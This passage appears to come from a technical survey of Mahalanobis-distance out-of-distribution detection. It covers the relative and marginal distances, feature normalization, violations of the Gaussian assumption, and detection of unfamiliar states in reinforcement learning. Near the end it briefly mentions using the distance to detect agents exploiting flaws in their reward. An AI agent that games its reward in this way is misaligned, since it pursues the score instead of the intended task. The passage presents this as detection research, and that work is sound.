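The class-conditional detector adds up deviations in every principal direction, including the many that do not help distinguish the classes. It can work well on far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. It has more difficulty with near-OOD inputs, such as a photograph of a dog shown to a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has wolves and foxes but no dogs. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) attributed this difficulty to the irrelevant directions and proposed a score that cancels their contribution. Other work finds that the Mahalanobis distance is effective because of these same directions.

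### How irrelevant directions hide an unfamiliar input

Ren and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two normal classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, and the OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features have the same distribution in every group. Each OOD mean lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so the first feature alone separates normal from OOD inputs almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 83%.

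The shift raises the average d² by 8² = 64, from 1,024 to 1,088. But d² has a standard deviation of about 45 for normal inputs and 48 for OOD inputs, mostly because of the irrelevant features. Gaussian scores with these averages and standard deviations would give an AUROC of 83.4%, so random variation in the irrelevant features accounts for the whole failure.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. In the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues, the OOD images deviated clearly more than the in-distribution images. In the remaining directions, the two groups looked alike on average, but those directions still made up a large part of the total score.

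### Subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian

The relative Mahalanobis distance compares two descriptions of the training data. The first is the usual one, with a mean μ_c for each class and a tied covariance Σ. The second ignores the labels and fits a single background Gaussian to all the training features, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If d_c² is the squared distance to class c and d₀² is the squared distance to the background, the score is

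min_c d_c² − d₀²

This is a likelihood ratio. For Gaussian densities, the log density under class c is −½(d_c² + ln|Σ| + p ln 2π), and the background has the same form with d₀² and Σ₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

ln p_c(f) − ln p₀(f) = −½(d_c² − d₀²) + ½ ln(|Σ₀|/|Σ|)

The last term is the same for every input, so the relative distance ranks inputs by how much better the best class fits them than the background does. The idea came from earlier work on generative models, in which Ren and others used a second model in the same way to cancel background patterns. In the simulation, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%.

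The table gives the main results from 2021, as AUROC in percent. ViT is an image network and BERT is a language model. "Pretrained" means the network had no further training on the normal classes.

| Network | Normal data | OOD data | Plain | Relative | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
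| Convolutional network | DNA of 10 bacteria | DNA of 60 other bacteria | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| ViT, pretrained | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| BERT, pretrained | Chatbot requests | Out-of-scope requests | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Chatbot requests | Out-of-scope requests | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

The relative distance helped most on networks without fine-tuning, where it beat the plain distance in every test. After fine-tuning, the plain distance was slightly better on both ViT tests and on the chatbot requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features irrelevant to the classes, which leaves less for the background distance to cancel.

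The DNA results complicate this explanation. As the convolutional network trained, its classification accuracy on test data rose from 82% to 86%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66% to 53%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy. With a fine-tuned BERT model, the plain distance peaked at 77.5% early in training, higher than the relative distance's final 72.0%. Later training evidently damaged useful information in the features, but a user without OOD examples would not know when to stop training.

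### Which kinds of novelty cancel

The background covariance is the tied covariance plus the spread of the class means:

Σ₀ = Σ + B, where B = Σ_c q_c (μ_c − μ₀)(μ_c − μ₀)ᵀ

and q_c is the share of training inputs in class c. Whiten the features with Σ, so that the variance within classes is 1 in every direction, and rotate them onto the principal directions of the whitened B. Let z be an input's coordinate along one of these directions, measured from the overall mean, and let m_c be the coordinate of the class mean. If b is the variance of the class means along this direction, the direction contributes

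(z − m_c)² − z²/(1 + b)

to the relative distance. When the class means do not differ along the direction, b and every m_c are zero, and the contribution is z² − z² = 0. An input can then deviate by any amount without changing its score.

In the earlier example, two equally common classes have means (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 within each class. The background has mean (0, 0), variance 1 + 4 = 5 in the first feature and variance 1 in the second.

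| Input | Plain distance | Background distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (6, 0), beyond one class | 16 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| (2, 10), far from all data | 100 | 100.8 | −0.8 |

The relative distance gives the point (2, 10) the same score as a class mean. It would give (2, 1,000) that score as well.

With C classes, the class means can differ in at most C − 1 of the whitened directions. These are also the only directions that affect the class probabilities under the tied Gaussian model, so two inputs with the same probabilities under this model always have the same relative distance. In a ten-class network with 512 features, the relative distance cannot detect changes in at least 503 directions. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 768 features, the class means can differ in every direction, so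 there may be no such directions.

Even then, the relative distance heavily discounts directions in which the variance between classes is small compared with the variance within them. If b is the ratio of the first variance to the second, a large deviation adds only about b/(1 + b) as much to the relative distance as to the plain distance. That fraction is 80% when b is 4 and 9% when b is 0.1.

### Information that the classifier does not use

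*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, by Kamoi and Kobayashi, argues that the plain distance works because of directions that matter little for classification. They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and split its 512 penultimate features into the first nine principal components and the other 503. A simple classifier was right 94.1% of the time whether it used all the components or only the first nine. With the other 503, it was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

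They then tried to detect house numbers with a partial Mahalanobis distance, which adds up only the terms for a chosen set of principal directions. The full distance had an AUROC of 93.9%. Using only directions 10 to 512 gave slightly more, and using only the first nine gave 88.1%, compared with 89.3% for Euclidean distance.

These experiments differ slightly, because the classification test took its principal components from the spread around the overall mean, while the partial distance used deviations from the class means. Kamoi and Kobayashi remove this difference with the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which fits one Gaussian to all the features and ignores the labels. Its AUROC was also 93.9%, both with all the components and with only components 10 to 512. So the components that could barely classify the images were enough to detect the house numbers.

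The marginal distance, which one group proposed as a detector, is the same quantity as d₀², the term that another group subtracts as noise in the relative distance.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

Most of this disagreement comes from the kind of OOD input tested. Ren and colleagues tested the marginal distance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 52.9%, hardly better than guessing, so subtracting it there removes mostly noise. The marginal distance reaches 93.9% on house numbers, and subtracting it in that case removes information that separates the OOD inputs well.

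They also repeated the test with partial distances. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the best partial distance used the top 76 directions and reached an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 75.0% for all directions and 81.1% for the relative distance. The 79.7% is somewhat inflated because they chose 76 by its performance on the test data. Removing the top directions made detection worse, which is the opposite of the house-number result.

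A rough calculation shows when cancelling helps. Suppose an OOD input has a squared shift of s_class in the directions that separate the classes and s_other in the rest. With ten classes and 512 Gaussian features, the plain distance separates it from normal inputs by about (s_class + s_other)/√1,024 standard deviations. If the classes are well separated, the relative distance separates it by about s_class/√18. The relative distance is therefore better unless s_other is more than about 6.5 times s_class. With 100 classes and 640 features, this threshold falls to about 1.5 times, because the relative distance then includes noise from 99 class-separating directions instead of nine.

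An input can therefore be far-OOD and still be detectable by the relative distance. The house numbers also deviated in the top nine directions, so the relative distance could probably detect many of them. It is more likely to miss an input that matches a known class in every feature the classifier uses but is unusual in some other way, such as a familiar object photographed with a faulty camera.

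Using both the relative and marginal distances avoids having to guess which kind of input will appear. The plain distance is their sum, so noise in one can hide a signal in the other. A detector could instead give each distance its own threshold and raise an alarm if either is exceeded. Choosing each threshold to give half the target false-alarm rate would keep the overall rate at or below the target.

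Kamoi and Kobayashi used logistic regression to combine the marginal distance with ODIN, which uses the classifier's output probabilities. They tuned the detectors on images of house numbers and tested them on other images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and OOD images from TinyImageNet, ODIN had an AUROC of 68.2%, the marginal distance 74.1% and the combination 86.3%. But with a ResNet trained on the same data, the combination scored 70.0%, below the 85.1% of the marginal distance alone. Regression weights that suit one kind of OOD data may not suit another.

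### Low-variance directions in newer networks

In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) sorted the principal directions in large pretrained image networks by variance and recomputed the FPR using only the first K directions, then only the last K. Some networks came close to their best result with a few of the highest-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer, pretrained on the roughly 21,000 categories of ImageNet-21k, achieved its best FPR mainly with the low-variance directions.

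They also measured how much more each direction contributed to the average OOD score than to the average normal score. Large differences did not guarantee good detection. One version of the BEiTv2 network had larger differences in many directions than another version but did no better overall. This is expected, because a direction can raise the average OOD score and still add so much scatter that the OOD and normal scores overlap.

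The vision transformer was one of the networks that gained most from the relative distance, even though its low-variance directions carried most of the signal. This is probably because a direction can have low variance and still be relevant to the classes. The relative distance discounts a direction when the variance between classes is small compared with the variance within them. If the variance between classes is 1, a large deviation keeps 91% of its weight when the variance within classes is 0.1, and only 9% when it is 10. In a general-purpose network, things like lighting and background may cause large variance within classes, which both the relative distance and the removal of top directions would suppress.

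In a network trained only on the normal classes, the top directions are more likely to separate those classes, which would explain why they carried the signal for Ren and colleagues. Discarding either end of the spectrum, whether by truncation or by cancelling, is therefore unsafe without testing.

Fine-tuning again removed most of the relative distance's advantage. Janiak and colleagues report FPRs, averaged over five OOD datasets, for twelve networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The relative distance had the lower FPR on seven networks and the plain distance on five, and both had a mean FPR of 37.2%.

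Microscope images also provide evidence that low-variance directions carry signal. *MaRS* (2026) reports that OOD deviations, relative to the normal variance, were 1.64 times as large in these directions as in those that hold the first 90% of the variance. Rippel and colleagues likewise found low-variance directions crucial for recognizing manufacturing defects.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

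Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, keep all the directions but change the covariance matrix for every input. They worry that unusual training images inflate the covariance in some directions, so that OOD inputs deviating in the same directions score too low. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the feature vector f by its length.
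2. Project it onto the residual space, which consists of the directions in which the tied covariance Σ has its smallest eigenvalues. Call the projection f_r.
3. Replace Σ by Σ − f_r f_rᵀ.
4. Compute the smallest distance to a class mean with the new matrix.

Guo and colleagues argue that reducing the covariance along f_r makes the distance more sensitive in that direction. This is true only if h = f_rᵀΣ⁻¹f_r is below 1, and their own measurements on ImageNet put it far above 1. With r = f − μ_c, the formula in their proof becomes

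adjusted d² = rᵀΣ⁻¹r − (f_rᵀΣ⁻¹r)²/(h − 1)

When h exceeds 1, the adjustment lowers the distance. When h is large, it removes almost all of the distance that lies along f_r.

For example, suppose the residual space has two directions, each with variance 0.01. The class mean projects to (0.3, 0) and the input to (0.3, 0.4). These directions add 16 to the ordinary squared distance and 5.3 to the adjusted one. If the input moves to (0.3, 0.8), the ordinary contribution rises to 64, but the adjusted one rises only to 7.1. In effect, the method limits how much the low-variance directions can add to the score. This may be why the adjusted scores varied less in the paper's comparison of CIFAR-100 with house numbers.

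The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Network | Training data | Plain Mahalanobis | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.6% | 51.8% |
| DeiT | ImageNet | 73.9% | 68.3% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| ViT | ImageNet | 27.1% | 26.9% |

The improvement is large on the first three networks and negligible on the last two. Much of it probably comes from dividing the features by their length, which the plain version does not do. With that step but no adjustment, the FPR on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet was 18.9%. The paper never tests normalized features and a tied covariance without the adjustment, which would isolate the adjustment's effect. On ResNet-50, straight-line distance on normalized features had an FPR of 46.2%, lower than the full method's.

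Restricting the adjustment to the residual space lowered the FPR from 60.5% to 51.8% on ResNet-50, but changed it by less than two percentage points on the two DenseNets and ViT.

The adjustment also works with the relative distance. Guo and colleagues tested both distances on near-OOD images, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from the other CIFAR dataset and from TinyImageNet. On average over the four combinations, the adjustment lowered the FPR from 73.3% to 62.5% for the plain distance and from 50.0% to 44.9% for the relative distance. Nearly all of the relative distance's gain came from the CIFAR-10 networks. A nearest-neighbour detector, which needs no covariance matrix, had an FPR of 48.0%.

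## The Gaussian assumption and how well network features meet it

The class-conditional detectors model each class as a Gaussian and use the same covariance matrix for all classes. This assumes that the data in each class are elliptical, with density falling steadily from the centre, that the tails are as thin as a Gaussian's, that each class forms a single cluster, and that every class has the same covariance. Network features violate all four assumptions to some degree, and the effect on detection depends on which one fails.

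### Rings and skewed features

If density depends only on d² and falls as d² rises, ranking observations by d² is equivalent to ranking them by density, even if the distribution is not Gaussian. When density does not depend on d² in this way, the ranking is wrong, and changing the threshold cannot correct it.

Suppose the reference observations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The mean is (0, 0), the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, so d² = 2(x₁² + x₂²). Every reference point scores 2, while the empty centre scores 0, so the detector treats the centre as more normal than any of the data. The chi-squared cutoff for a 2.5% false-alarm rate is 7.4, so the detector also accepts everything outside the ring up to a radius of 1.92. A conformal threshold would sit at 2 and reject the points outside the ring, but it would still accept the centre.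 For the distance to rank points correctly, the density must fall from the centre outwards as well as being symmetrical.

When a Gaussian has many features, almost all observations lie at a similar Mahalanobis distance from the mean. With 1,024 features, d² averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so practically no normal observation scores below 800. Nothing in the reference sample lies near the mean, even though the density is highest there. A second, lower threshold would catch inputs that are suspiciously close to the mean, such as the disconnected sensors described earlier, whose idle values score zero. It would add few false alarms and seems worth including when p is large.

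Skewed data cause a milder error. In ResNets, for example, the penultimate features cannot be negative. A single feature with density e^(−f) has mean 1 and variance 1, so the values 0 and 2 both score 1, although the density at 0 is 7.4 times as high. The value −0.5 is impossible but scores only 2.25, while 4 scores 9 even though 1.8% of normal inputs exceed it. The error is probably smaller for a whole feature vector, because each principal direction mixes many features, which tends to reduce skew.

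### Heavy tails

Elliptical data with heavy tails keep the right ranking but need a different cutoff. For two features that follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the share of normal observations with d² above c is

(1 + c)^(−3/2)

compared with e^(−c/2) for Gaussian data. Both formulas use the true mean and covariance.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Chi-squared cutoff | Actual rate | Correct cutoff |
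|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.4% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 3.1% | 20.5 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 1.75% | 99 |

The chi-squared cutoff is nearly right for a target false-alarm rate of 5%, but at 0.1% it gives more than 17 times the intended number of false alarms, so checking only at 5% would not reveal the problem. A conformal threshold corrects the rate without any assumption about the tails, but it raises the cutoff from 13.8 to about 99, and the detector then misses anomalies that score between those values.

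The problem is much worse with many features. A Student t vector is a Gaussian vector with every feature multiplied by the same random positive number. Adding up more features averages out the Gaussian variation but not the variation in the shared multiplier. With 1,024 features and three degrees of freedom, the chi-squared cutoff meant to flag 0.1% of normal observations would flag about 17% of them.

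### Several clusters, or several shapes

A class with two clusters has its mean in the gap between them. Suppose one of 1,000 classes consists of two equally large clusters, 10 standard deviations to either side of the class mean, and the features are otherwise Gaussian with a shared covariance. The split class hardly affects the tied covariance. With 1,024 features, its members have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,115 from the class mean, compared with 1,024 for other classes. A threshold set to flag 5% of in-distribution inputs is about 1,100, so the detector flags most of the split class. An input halfway between the clusters is at the class mean in the direction that separates them, so its unusual position adds nothing to its distance.

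Neural collapse gives some reason to expect one compact cluster per class. Kim and Yoon note that networks rarely reach complete collapse. Their theory uses a weaker condition, that every input's distance to its own class mean is less than half the distance between class means. This condition keeps the classes apart but allows any shape within a class. Shrinking a class does not by itself make it fit the Gaussian assumption better, because d² measures deviations relative to the remaining spread.

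When class covariances differ, false alarms concentrate in the more variable classes, as in the earlier example of a class with 20% extra variance. A shared threshold is too lenient around an unusually compact class, so the detector misses anomalies there.

### Feature norms in trained networks

Müller and Hein tested these premises on image networks trained on ImageNet. They began with the feature norm, the length of the feature vector. For a Gaussian class with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared norm has average tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖² and variance

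Σᵢ (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ)

where the sum runs over the principal directions and μᵢ is the mean's coordinate along direction i. With 1,024 features of variance 1 and a class mean of squared length 300, the squared norm averages 1,324 with a standard deviation of 57. The norm itself therefore varies by only about 2%.

The norms of Gaussian features vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance, so the formula alone is not enough to show that a network's features are not Gaussian. Müller and Hein therefore drew artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their norms with those of the real features. In SwinV2-B, the real norms varied far more, both within and between classes. The deviations from the class means also had much heavier tails than a Gaussian along individual directions.

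The check for equal covariances uses the squared relative deviation of each class's variance from the tied variance along a random direction, averaged over all directions and classes. SwinV2-B scored 0.26. The square root is 0.51, so a class's variance in a given direction typically differs from the tied variance by about half. Sampling error explains almost none of this, because with equal true covariances and about 1,280 Gaussian observations per class, the score would be about 0.002.

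ViT-B16, a vision transformer trained with a combination of data augmentation and regularization called augreg, met the assumptions much better. Its norms varied little, its tails were nearly Gaussian and its deviation score was 0.05. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, its FPR was 31.3% on NINCO, a set of OOD images from which researchers had removed pictures of ImageNet classes. The FPR of SwinV2-B was 58.2%, although it classifies ImageNet more accurately.

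### Why images with short feature vectors escape

Variation in feature norms can cause the detector to miss an OOD input, because it raises the threshold and lets an input with a short feature vector score low whatever its direction.

Continue the example with 1,024 features of variance 1 and class means of squared length 300. A normal input's features are μ_c + g, where g is Gaussian noise, and d² averages 1,024. Now multiply the whole vector by a factor s. The deviation from the class mean becomes (s − 1)μ_c + sg, so d² averages

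300(s − 1)² + 1,024s²

The average score is 1,487 with s = 1.2 and 667 with s = 0.8, so a 20% change in length moves the score by eight to ten standard deviations. If one normal input in twenty has s above 1.3, the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs rises from about 1,100 to 1,760.

An OOD input can have a feature vector with the typical squared length of 1,324 that is perpendicular to every class mean. Its score is then 1,324 + 300 = 1,624. A detector would easily flag this input if the norms of normal inputs were nearly constant, but they vary, so the threshold is higher and the detector misses it. Multiplying the feature vector by α changes the score to 1,324α² + 300. At half length, the input scores 631, well below the average for normal inputs, and a vector of zeros scores 300.

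Müller and Hein ran this experiment on SwinV2-B. They multiplied the features of the OOD images, taken from NINCO, by a constant and left those of the normal images unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image at double length and accepted all of them at half length or less, down to the zero vector. As with the ring, the detector treats a region near the origin as normal even though the data lie elsewhere.

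Natural OOD photographs often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, but black or single-coloured images have short ones because they cause little activity in the network. Simple synthetic images like these should be among the easiest to reject. Across 17 sets of them, however, the plain distance accepted more than 10% of the images in 10 sets with SwinV2-B and in 14 sets with a CLIP-pretrained transformer.

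### Dividing each feature vector by its length

*Mahalanobis++* addresses this by replacing every feature vector f with f/‖f‖ before computing the class means and the tied covariance, and doing the same to each new input. This requires no retraining or tuning. After this step, both SwinV2-B and the CLIP network passed all 17 tests with synthetic images.

The method's assumptions also hold better after normalization. The tails move closer to a Gaussian's, and the deviation score of SwinV2-B falls from 0.26 to 0.12. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the rejected ones came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after it. The ideal is about 923 classes, rather than the 1,000 that Müller and Hein give, because with 50 test images per class and a 5% chance of rejecting each, about 77 classes would have no rejected image by chance.

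Even so, covariances with a deviation score of 0.12 are far from equal. At that score, the variance of a class typically differs from the tied variance by 35%. A threshold derived from the chi-squared distribution would remain unsafe.

The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, averaged over 44 ImageNet networks.

| Score | OOD data | Original features | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Five datasets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
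| Relative Mahalanobis | Five datasets | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | NINCO only | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | NINCO only | 49.2% | 43.2% |

Normalization improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks and the relative distance on 39. One network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, improved from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that network, the average gain for the plain distance would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

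The relative distance gains less from normalization, probably because it already cancels part of the norm's effect. A larger feature norm increases both the distance to the nearest class and the distance to the background Gaussian, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared increase. After normalization, the plain distance is better on average over the five datasets, and the two are nearly equal on NINCO.

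### Networks that get worse

The three networks that got worse were two augreg transformers and a ResNet-50. ViT-B16-augreg rose from 25.7% to 28.3%, and the larger ViT-L16-augreg from 21.0% to 23.9%. Their norms already varied little, so normalization had nothing to correct, but it still discarded the norm, which apparently carried some useful information.

With normalized features, ResNet-50's average FPR rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. It fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two near-OOD datasets but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three far-OOD datasets. ResNet-101 had the same pattern, but its loss on far-OOD data was smaller and its overall average improved. The far-OOD losses probably occur because the norm helps these networks recognize images very unlike ImageNet, and normalization removes it. After normalization, an input whose feature vector points in the same direction as a normal one gets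 the same score, even if the original vector was ten times as long.

The result for ResNet-50 depends on how the network was trained as well as on its architecture. In Kim and Yoon's tests, described earlier, normalization nearly halved the FPR of another ResNet-50. With a ResNet-18, the FPR fell from 66.5% to 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.7% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon used a large ridge, so it is hard to credit all of the improvement to normalization, but its direction agrees with Müller and Hein's results.

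### Adjusting how much of the norm to keep

Janiak and colleagues turn normalization into a matter of degree. They replace each feature vector f by

f/‖f‖^β

which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖f‖^(1−β). Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives every vector length 1. Take two vectors of lengths 10 and 40. With β = 0.5 the ratio of their lengths falls from 4 to 2. With β = 2 the originally longer vector becomes the shorter one, and a negative β exaggerates the difference.

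The method chooses β using only normal data, by searching values between −2 and 2. For each value, it multiplies two properties of the transformed features. One is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the data fill around a typical point. The other is how steeply the eigenvalues of the tied covariance fall off. As β changes, this product usually has a peak or a trough inside the range, and the method takes the β at the most pronounced one. The rule is based mostly on the empirical finding that the same product predicted differences in FPR between networks.

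The table gives the average FPR over five OOD datasets for the twelve ImageNet networks in the main comparison and for two transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

| Networks | Original (β = 0) | Unit length (β = 1) | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| All twelve, plain distance | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
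| All twelve, relative distance | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

Unit-length normalization improved the plain distance by only 1.2 points here, compared with 7.6 in Müller and Hein's larger collection. Choosing β added another 0.7, but more than two thirds of that came from the two transformers in the table. On the other ten networks, the chosen β beat unit length by an average of only 0.2 points. The method is mainly useful for detecting when normalization would do harm.

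A user might do nearly as well with a simpler check, which is to plot d² against the feature norm for held-out normal inputs and normalize only if the two are clearly related. In most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, d² rose with the norm for both normal and OOD images, but in the augreg network it did not. If the check had led a user to keep the original features for the two transformers and scale features to unit length for the other ten networks, the average FPR would have been 35.5%, compared with 35.3% for the chosen β.

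### An independent comparison

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares detectors under a common protocol. A later revision added normalized Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, the study covers 47 networks and eight OOD datasets, or 376 combinations. Its error measure is how often a detector accepts an input it should reject, combined over all thresholds. A detector's regret is its error minus that of the best of the 21 detectors on the same combination.

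Normalization lowered the regret of the Mahalanobis distance in 83% of the combinations and cut its average regret from 0.0160 to 0.0072. The normalized distance was the best of all 21 detectors in 34% of the combinations, more often than any other detector, while the plain distance was best in 6%. These results are good evidence that normalization helps, but the figures are not directly comparable with an FPR.

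However, NNGuide, which combines the classifier's confidence with similarity to nearby training examples, was a safer single choice than the normalized distance, with an average regret of 4.6 compared with 7.2. The normalized distance usually works very well on transformers and ConvNeXt networks but can fail badly on older convolutional designs. Its average regret was only about 1.4 on the 20 ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT networks, so its overall average implies about 11.5 on the other 27, which include 16 versions of ResNet-50.

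On smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, normalization helped in 93% of the cases with VGG-13, a small convolutional network, and in 61% with a fine-tuned transformer. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found that the normalized distance was still rarely among the best detectors on these datasets. Müller and Hein reported better results on CIFAR-100. Normalization lowered the average FPR of eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%, and the normalized distance had the best average of the detectors they compared.

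### Does better normality cause the improvement?

Müller and Hein attribute the failures of the plain distance to violations of the Gaussian assumption. Their best evidence is a pair of transformers, augreg and augreg2, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different learning rates and data augmentation. The augreg2 network classifies slightly better, but its norms vary much more and its FPR is 54.2%, compared with 25.7% for augreg. Normalization brings its deviation score almost down to augreg's level but lowers its FPR only to 38.2%, so the irregular norms account for at most part of the gap.

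Networks whose features fit the premises better do not reliably detect OOD inputs better. The table compares each network's deviation scores with its average FPR over five OOD datasets. All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k or a subset of it.

| Network | Deviation score, original | Deviation score, normalized | FPR, original | FPR, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
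| ViT-B16-miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| EVA02-B14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |

The miil network had the largest drop in FPR, although its deviation score hardly changed. ConvNeXtV2-B had the worst deviation score after normalization and tied for the best FPR. For the eleven networks with both figures, the correlation between the drop in deviation score and the drop in FPR is about 0.5, but only about 0.1 without ViT-B16-augreg. The deviation score measures only how equal the covariances are, so these correlations do not rule out a benefit from lighter tails.

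Janiak and colleagues also found that the most Gaussian features did not always give the best detection. Moderate positive values of β often brought the features closest to the Gaussian model, but on some networks a larger or even a negative β separated OOD images better. Their other explanation is based on how much log d² varies among normal inputs. Raising β reduced this variation in the BEiTv2 and CLIP networks but increased it in a ViT. When normal scores vary more, they overlap more with the OOD scores, which would explain why normalization can hurt detection.

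*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also normalizes features, but does so to avoid an ill-conditioned covariance matrix when one principal direction holds most of the variance. Ill-conditioning could matter with few observations or a badly chosen ridge, but it is unlikely to explain the results on ImageNet, where the tied covariance is estimated almost exactly.

The scaling experiment on SwinV2-B is the clearest evidence that norms matter directly. Changing the length of the OOD vectors moved the FPR from 0% to 100%, while the in-distribution data, and so their departure from a Gaussian, stayed the same. Better normality therefore probably accompanies much of the improvement rather than causing it. The effects of norms and normality are hard to separate because samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian have nearly constant norms, so removing variation in length also makes the features more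 Gaussian.

A sharper test would rescale every OOD vector to the average length of the normal vectors and leave the normal vectors unchanged. This would not make the normal vectors any more Gaussian, so any improvement would have to come from changing the lengths of the OOD vectors.

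## Detecting unfamiliar states and reward hacking in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the settings described so far, a system's actions affect the inputs it receives later. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, observes a state and chooses an action using its policy, which is usually a neural network. The action affects the next state and earns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward over time.

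The Mahalanobis distance can identify states unlike those the policy was trained on. Researchers have also applied it to an agent's output, first to detect when the agent is exploiting a flaw in its reward and then as a penalty during training.

### A Gaussian for each action

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the class-conditional detector to agents. They released a first version in 2021. Game states have no class labels, so their method, MDX, uses the policy's actions as the classes:

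1. Run the trained policy and record the network's features and the chosen action in each state.
2. Reduce the features to their leading principal components.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian to the states in which the policy chose each action.
4. For a new state, compute d² to every action's Gaussian, and raise an alarm if the smallest exceeds a chi-squared cutoff.

A robust version replaces the ordinary mean and covariance with minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimates, in case some reference states are abnormal.

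Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on Atari games with three kinds of abnormal state: frames with random noise, frames altered by an attacker to mislead the policy, and frames from a different game. They report that it was effective. The published version adds control tasks and driving scenarios. The Atari results are now mainly of historical interest. A frame from another game is also far-OOD, so detecting it is weak evidence that the detector would catch a small change within the same game.

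As with image classes, fitting a separate Gaussian to each action takes plenty of data per action, and a tied covariance would help with rare actions. Consecutive frames of a game are also nearly identical, so a recording contains less information than its number of frames suggests.

Outliers can still affect the robust version if an ordinary principal component analysis comes first. They can change which directions the analysis keeps, and the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator cannot recover discarded directions.

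### Why the chi-squared cutoff is wrong

For Gaussian features with known parameters, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a state to the mean for its own action follows a chi-squared distribution. The detector uses the smallest of several such distances, which is never larger than the distance for the state's own action.

Suppose a single feature has variance 1 and two equally common actions have means −1 and 1. The chi-squared cutoff for a 5% false-alarm rate is 3.84, or 1.96 standard deviations. States between the means are never that far from the nearer mean, so only states below −2.96 or above 2.96 raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is 2.5%. With ten actions whose means are spaced two standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.5%. This shortfall below 5% disappears when the actions form well-separated clusters, and it is usually smaller with many features.

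This error makes the detector miss anomalies, while errors in the estimated covariances cause false alarms, and the two need not cancel. A conformal threshold on the smallest distance corrects for both, and Zhang and colleagues added a conformal version of the detector.

Conformal thresholds require exchangeable scores, but the scores of successive states in an episode (one complete run of the task) are not exchangeable. One solution is to calibrate on only the highest score from each normal episode. This also keeps false alarms from accumulating over many states, because the threshold then limits the share of normal episodes with any false alarm.

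### What the features leave out

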